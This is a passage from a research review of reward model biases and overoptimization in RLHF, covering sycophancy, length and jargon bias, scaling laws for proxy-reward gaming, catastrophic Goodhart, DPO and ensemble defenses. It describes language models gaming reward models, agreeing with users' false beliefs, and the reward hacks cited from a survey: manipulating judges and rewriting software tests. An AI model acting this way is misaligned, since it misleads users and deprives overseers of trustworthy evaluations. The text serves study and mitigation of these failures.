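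Do reward models merely copy what people like, or do they go further? Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had people and models judge the same pairs for five features:

- length, meaning extra words without extra substance
- structure, mainly the use of lists
- jargon that the question doesn't call for
- sycophancy, here meaning language that validates the user's view
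- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as fluency, GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature, and the two rewritten texts were compared. Such pairs are called counterfactual because they approximate the same answer with and without the feature.

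Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers recruited these people online, except for vagueness, where the researchers judged the technical answers themselves. They tested three language models used as judges and four open reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion weights and were all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons.

The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people chose it. They favored length and jargon much more than people did. They scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, while people chose it in 34%. They scored the version with jargon higher in 48%, while people chose it in 21%. The gap was also large for vagueness, where the reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models favored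 it slightly less often, but the language models used as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is due to noise in the human votes. The paper scores agreement among the three judges as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, so random votes would average 0.75. The judges averaged 0.86 for vagueness and 0.81 for structure, but only 0.74 for sycophancy and 0.72 for length. For sycophancy and length, the majority on any single pair could therefore easily have gone the other way. The overall rates for length are still informative, since random votes would not have produced 34%.

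The researchers also correlated the strength of each feature in an answer with whether the answer was chosen. The average correlation was slightly negative for people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positive for the reward models' choices (+0.36).

To trace the cause, they examined 2,500 of the Skywork training comparisons. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, although people mostly rejected jargon in the counterfactual pairs. Jargon probably accompanied something that raters did value, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon as well.

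The biases towards length, vagueness and sycophancy are harder to trace to the training data. Each feature's correlation with raters' choices was about the same in the training sample as in the counterfactual pairs. People leaned towards the shorter answer in those pairs, so a simple imbalance in the Skywork data doesn't explain why the reward models favored length. The cause could be combinations of features, or the language models the reward models started from.

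As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary comparisons from Arena. The average distance between the reward models' rates and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

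| Feature | Change in how often reward models favor the version with the feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

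The correction clearly improved the reward models' agreement with people only on vagueness and jargon. The method puts the feature only in losing answers, so it teaches the reward model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. This helps when the model overrates the feature. But the reward models didn't favor structure or sycophancy more than people did to begin with, and the correction made them favor both less than people do. The study also didn't train a policy against the corrected models, so it didn't test whether the policy's answers would improve.

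### Sycophancy as a learned preference

Sycophancy also includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model used these labels to predict the raters' choices and was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data.

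With the other features held equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

The researchers tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer was a developed argument and the bare correction was a short denial, so length and detail may account for much of the result. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions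 it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the users who held the false belief, and they couldn't look anything up, so some probably just failed to recognize the error.

Best-of-n sampling with this reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistake, but Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often during reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training, so raters' choices can't be the only cause.

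Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases agreement with a false belief. For the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, their result amounts to

new odds of agreeing = old odds · M(agree) / M(correct)

M(agree) is the average of exp(r / β) over the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and M(correct) is the same average over those that don't. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and agreement adds 0.24 points to the reward. A 0.24-point advantage corresponds to a 56% chance of winning a comparison, the top of the range that Sharma and colleagues found. At β = 0.1, the policy would agree 83% of the time. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, its odds of agreeing are near zero, and multiplying them by the same factor has little effect.

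These are averages of exponentials of the scores, so a few very high scores can dominate them. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while 1 in 100 agreeing answers scores 1 and the rest score 0. Corrections score far higher on average, and at β = 1 training makes agreement rarer. At β = 0.1, M(agree) is about 221 and M(correct) is about 7.4, so the odds of agreeing rise thirtyfold. A developer who checks only the average scores would miss this increase. Shapira and colleagues found that higher rewards for agreement were common and changed the policy's behavior in every configuration they tried.

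More recent evidence suggests that raters contribute less to sycophancy than the early work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers from three collections of human comparisons. To separate appropriate agreement from sycophancy, a language model first judged whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the winning answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

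Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. With valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Arena. With invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23 points in Arena but only 3 in Anthropic's data. For the same kind of claim, raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The collections differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of these. The study didn't train reward models on the data.

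In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small policy with scores from a language model that followed written criteria. They compared criteria that emphasized a value such as supportiveness with criteria that favored its opposite. Across 20 values chosen as likely to reward agreement, the difference in inappropriate agreement between the two grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000.

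A reward model can become sycophantic even if raters prefer agreement only when the user is right. If the user is right in most comparisons, "agree with the user" predicts the preferred response nearly as well as "agree when the user is right", and applying it doesn't require factual knowledge. Only comparisons in which the user is wrong and the rater prefers the correction distinguish the two rules, and raters most need to know the answer themselves in those comparisons.

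## What happens when a language model is optimized against a reward model?

At first, the answers usually get better, but with enough further optimization they get worse even as the reward model's score keeps rising. Developers had often seen this overoptimization by 2022, but measuring it carefully was expensive because people would need to judge many new answers at every stage of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

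### The gold-model experiment

The OpenAI researchers used an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion weights as the gold reward. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the winner. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They deliberately made the proxies smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, so the proxy should also be too small to copy the gold model fully.

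Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward so that one point equals one standard deviation.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million weights, the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge" (proxy reward 0.23, gold reward 0.48). Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy reward 0.90, gold reward −0.34). Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold reward rose back to 0.55. Results for a single prompt are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

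### Two curves and a worked example

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how quickly the gains erode. Each method has its own values. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which has the same letter by convention.)

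For best-of-n, if scores are normally distributed, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. This is because the highest of n scores lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large, while the divergence grows roughly as ln n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, for normally distributed gold rewards, no policy can gain more than √(2 · KL) standard deviations.

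The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy. But the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Suppose every possible answer has a rank u between 0 (lowest score) and 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with density n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives

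KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16, this is about 1.84 nats (2.773 − 0.938), so d is 1.35. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. If a model often repeats itself, 16 draws contain only a few different answers, and choosing among them moves the policy less than the formula gives.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β · d.

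The coefficients in the table are illustrative and don't come from the paper. They are α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The proxy reward is set to 0.9 · d for best-of-n and 0.5 · d for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, but it grew roughly in proportion to d at large distances.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
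|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| Best-of-147 (peak) | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning (peak) | 20.1 | 4.48 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0.39 |

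As the number of draws increases from 147 to 60,000, the proxy reward rises by more than half and the gold reward falls by a third, ending lower than it was at 16 draws. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would choose 60,000 draws. The same happens in reinforcement learning, where the proxy reward more than doubles after the gold reward peaks, while the gold reward falls by more than half.

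KL divergence also increases at very different rates under the two methods. In the experiments, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. Ten nats is therefore a lot of optimization for best-of-n and little for reinforcement learning, so a KL limit that works for one method is not a useful guide for the other. When the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

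Gao and colleagues also tried adding the KL penalty, which stopped the policy from drifting beyond a certain distance. At any given distance, the gold reward was the same as without the penalty but the proxy reward was higher, so the gap between them was wider. In this experiment, the penalty was no more useful than stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

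### Larger reward models, more comparisons, larger policies

Larger proxies gave better results. The coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of weights. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size and only β fell as size increased, so larger proxies reached a higher peak in gold reward, and reached it later.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To check whether the small datasets had simply allowed too few training steps, the researchers made four passes through 2,000 comparisons instead of one. The gold reward did not change, and the validation loss was 0.684 instead of 0.686, where guessing would give 0.693. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and clearly raised the gold reward. There was weak evidence that reward models with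 the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain grows with

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their argument treats each possible answer as having its own random quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the others, so the best a policy can do is to pick the best of those 2M. If every answer suits every prompt, the gain is at most √(2 · ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. Raising M from 10,000 to a million lifts this limit from 4.5 to 5.4, a gain of 21% for a hundred times as much data. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the information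 in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Real reward models learn about answers they have never seen, but this argument assumes they don't, so the formula needed testing. Aouad and colleagues tested it using a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts from Arena. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and in every setting they tested it fitted significantly better than linear or square-root growth.

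A policy with 6 billion weights started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although the more capable policy might have been expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how alignment problems change with scale, notes that this finding rests on only two policy sizes. Both policies were also far smaller than today's leading models.

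### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, which distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions of the law.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection of upward errors. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The highest of 16 proxy rewards is on average 2.5 points above the mean. Half of that is noise, so the gold reward of the selected answer is only 1.25 above the mean. In general, the expected gold reward is

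gold reward above its mean = proxy reward above its mean · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With 1,000 draws, the proxy reward rises to 4.6 and the gold reward to 2.3. The gap between them grows, but the gold reward never falls. This kind of error explains why a policy's gold reward is lower than its proxy reward, but not why further optimization makes the policy worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the policy reaches answers unlike those in the training comparisons, such as the helpdesk assistant's 2,000-word answers. They also attribute the β term mostly to this cause, and interpret its decline in larger proxies as a sign that those proxies are more robust. The experiment did not vary the causes separately, so this remains an interpretation.

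A misspecified reward model can also mislead the policy on answers much like those in the training data, by giving credit for a surface feature such as length. This is causal Goodhart in the classification. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If such a trait is overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers, stronger optimization makes it more frequent. Shapira and colleagues applied this result to sycophancy, but it holds for any such trait, and for best-of-n as well.

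In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists manipulating judges and rewriting software tests among the known forms of reward hacking.

### When a KL penalty fails

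A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to the starting model for the reward model's errors not to matter. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether it can do this depends on how rare extreme errors are. They write the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

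Suppose that, among the starting model's answers, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore reach any average reward, however high, with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers stay as they were. As long as true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

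If the error has a light tail, the policy can't reduce the KL divergence it needs by using rarer, larger errors. For example, if the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), gaining the same 10 points takes about 10 nats of KL divergence whether the policy uses errors of 1,000 or of a million. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound.

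The error must be independent of quality; it is not enough for it to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of average. Only about one answer in a billion has a quality of 6, so a reward of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error. The selected answers stay mediocre however high the developer sets the threshold.

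Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, to see which case applies in practice. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored only 1.9 points more than the chat model's usual answers. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it could have missed worse errors.

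Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which is puzzling if errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that answers the proxy overrates also tend to be bad. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but not the kind of overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured.

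A low average error on the training data does not guarantee a good policy either, because the average weights each answer by how often the starting model writes it, and optimization changes those frequencies. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points but scores every other answer correctly. The average error is 0.000002 points, and a dataset of 100,000 pairs drawn from the starting model for this prompt would have an 18% chance of including the answer. If the answer's inflated score is 2 points above all the others, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of 0.1 gives it 99.8% of the time, because its odds grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

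A low enough average error would rule out this case, but how low depends on the rarest answer that could do damage. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar 2023 proof by Zhu and others that, in a simple class of models, the maximum-likelihood reward converges to the true one with enough comparisons, yet a policy trained on it can fail. Training on a pessimistic version of the reward, which lowers scores where there is little data, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant answers.

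### Overoptimization in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model to query. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons with a different loss. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they counted how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

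With all three methods, the win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as the policy moved away from the starting model. When the constraint was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so these results don't establish that the relationship is logarithmic.

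The model with 1 billion weights overoptimized almost at once, and the one with 6.9 billion did so much less. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiment, because in DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, and larger reward models held up better in the earlier experiment too. IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, was the most resistant, and showed little or no overoptimization with 6.9 billion weights.

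The smaller models also relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, so the policy was exploiting other features too.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to answers outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one rater preferred A to B while another preferred B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is the same whether the policy gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and C the remaining 98%, although no rater has ever seen C. With real text, nearly all possible answers are like C, because the comparisons cover only a tiny share of them.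 In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data and made both answers in the comparison less likely.

A developer cannot easily detect this from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward model's accuracy in ranking pairs had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size.

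### Fresh comparisons

If the reward model fails on answers it has not seen, developers can collect comparisons of the policy's new answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this would achieve. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds

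β · d · ln k

to the gold reward. In the worked example, a single run to d = 10 ended with a gold reward of 0.39. Four rounds of 2.5 each would end at 3.17. The extra term involves only β, so fresh comparisons would do nothing about the selection of random errors, which affects α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million weights, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion weights labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's divergence reached about 200 nats, while after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and every variant still showed a small amount of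 overoptimization after the fourth.

The best variant trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and restarted the policy from the original supervised model each time. Pooling the comparisons provides more data, which helps by itself. Using comparisons from a more recent policy also helps, since a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, did much better than the first one. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the latest. Combining reward models worked better with the larger proxies, where it came close to pooling the data.

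Continuing from the previous policy did worst. If a policy had overoptimized in an early round, better reward models later could not repair it, partly because its answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies improved results steadily but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong. Restarting is safer, but it discards what the policy has learned. The poor results from continuing limit the use of the earlier forecast, because its assumption that distances add up describes a policy that continues from round to round.

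Wang and colleagues are more skeptical about repeated rounds. They argue that the policy and evaluator adapt to each other and often end up with the same blind spots. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this, because its gold model both labelled the comparisons and measured the outcome. If the gold model overrated apologies, each new round would have trained the proxy to overrate them too, and the higher gold reward would have looked like an improvement.

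### From gold models to people

The same limitation applies to every experiment with a gold model. A fall in the gold reward shows that the proxy has diverged from the gold model, which has its own biases toward surface features. If both models favor long answers, both scores rise as the policy pads its text, so the padding looks like progress in the experiment even though readers would see it as filler. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. It would make their curves overstate how far a policy can safely be optimized.

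Other simplifications make the proxy look better than it would with human labels. The gold model labelled every pair consistently, while people disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. Aouad and colleagues added random label noise and report that their formula still held, but random noise is easier to average out than a mistake that labellers share.

The general shape of the curve is much better supported than any particular number. It has appeared with gold models of 6 and 7 billion weights, with GPT-4 as the judge, with best-of-n, reinforcement learning and DPO, and on several sets of prompts. Studies since 2024 have mostly refined the account by showing how the curve depends on data and by testing repeated rounds. The point at which the gold reward peaks varies with the reward model, the data and the method, so a developer cannot take a safe KL divergence from these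 papers and apply it to human raters.

The gold-model design also leaves out errors in the raters' judgement. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a simulated robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold reward based on those raters' choices would have kept rising as the hand got better at appearing to grasp the ball.

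## Which training methods limit gaming, and by how much?

The standard defenses against gaming are a KL penalty and early stopping. Both limit the harm a flawed reward model can do, but they also limit how much the policy can improve. Researchers have therefore tried to let the policy move further before its answers get worse by combining several reward models, reducing the incentive to pursue very high scores, discounting scores that look unreliable, and retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

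### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others. An ensemble merges the scores of several reward models into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of merging scores r₁ to r_k:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

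penalized mean = mean − λ · variance of r₁, …, r_k

The coefficient λ sets how strongly disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose the helpdesk company uses three reward models to score three answers about a broken printer, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines that fix the fault | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
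| Long apology without a fix | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 2,000-word manual | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

The mean ranks the apology above the fix because Model 1's error outweighs the other two scores. The minimum and the penalized mean rank the fix higher. But all three rules rank the manual first because the models overrate it equally, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

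Merging scores requires a common baseline, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of a model's scores for a prompt. Model 2 could score every answer about the printer 10 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then always be Model 2's score, and the ensemble would work no better than Model 2 alone. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss, which keeps the two scores in each comparison centered near zero.

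**Tests with a gold model.** *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a gold model with 7 billion weights and repeated its experiments with 25% of the training labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble had five reward models, usually of 44 million weights. All five used the same base model and training data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training comparisons.

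In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the reward model ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single reward models when labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. There was no overoptimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking their minimum or a penalized mean, but there was with the plain mean when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, using the minimum or the penalized mean of an ensemble's reward scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline in the policy's performance without noticeably limiting its gains. With a single reward model, stopping the decline took a coefficient of 0.2, which did limit the gains. The reward models had trained for five epochs, longer than many developers consider safe, so part of the ensembles' advantage may come from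 averaging out overfitting.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human choices for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of a policy's 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers.

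For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model of 3 billion parameters beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the score from the judge, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, fell in some runs even as the policy's own objective rose. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles from separate pretraining runs. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, detected more gaming than the judge did.

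Some forms of gaming survived even when every reward model in the ensemble came from a separate pretraining run. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a certain list format. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers used it. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well on answers near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all members can make the same wrong extrapolation.

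The two studies disagree partly because a gold-model test can't detect biases that the ensemble shares with the gold model, and reversing labels at random doesn't add such biases.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging models. Suppose each model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 84% of the time, and the gap between the two answers' scores is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models with independent errors raises the accuracy to 98.7%. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, five models reach only 90.2%, and even an unlimited number can't exceed 92.1%.

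Running an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the compute of running one, and pretraining each member separately takes far more. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a merged reward model, also describes ensembles that use less compute because their members share most of the network. The members can differ only in their output layers or have their own small sets of LoRA weights. In one comparison the paper cites, the LoRA version was more effective against gaming.

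WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than with one model. According to UMM-RM, weight averaging makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar data. But averaging usually works only when the networks started from the same pretrained model, so it can't use the differences between pretraining runs that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also produces only one score per answer, so training can't penalize disagreement between the reward models.

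### Reducing the incentive to chase high scores

A KL penalty may only delay the decline in gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with 1 billion weights trained using a KL coefficient of 0.01. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have kept the best policy, but without a gold model, a developer would have to pay people to judge new answers at several points in training to recognize it.

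With a KL budget, the developer sets a maximum divergence K instead of a fixed penalty. The algorithm raises the penalty coefficient β when the policy exceeds K and lowers β when the policy is well below K. Some fixed β would also produce the best policy within the budget, so the budget doesn't improve the trade-off between score and divergence. But if overfitting has inflated the score gaps, a fixed β lets the policy drift further than intended, while a budget still limits the drift.

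Developers can also limit the proxy reward. In the worked example for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked when the proxy reward reached 2.24. A constraint could remove the incentive to push the proxy reward beyond 2.24, but it wouldn't raise the peak gold reward. Developers would again need human judgments or a gold model to find that limit.

Bounded reward shaping makes each further point of score worth less. One version compares every answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

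shaped reward = σ(r(answer) − r(reference))

The shaped reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a bad answer scores 6 points above the reference. At β = 0.1, the raw scores would multiply its odds relative to the reference by e⁶⁰, while the shaped reward multiplies them by about 145.

Part of that difference is only a change of scale. Near the reference, the shaped reward rises a quarter as fast as the raw score, so the fair comparison is with raw scores at β = 0.4, which would still multiply the odds by e¹⁵, or 3.3 million. Shaping is therefore a strong defense against rare, extreme errors. It does little about moderate ones, because it keeps the reward model's ranking of answers to a prompt. If padding raises an answer's score from 1 point to 2, the policy still gains by padding, and best-of-n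 sampling picks the same answer as it would without shaping.

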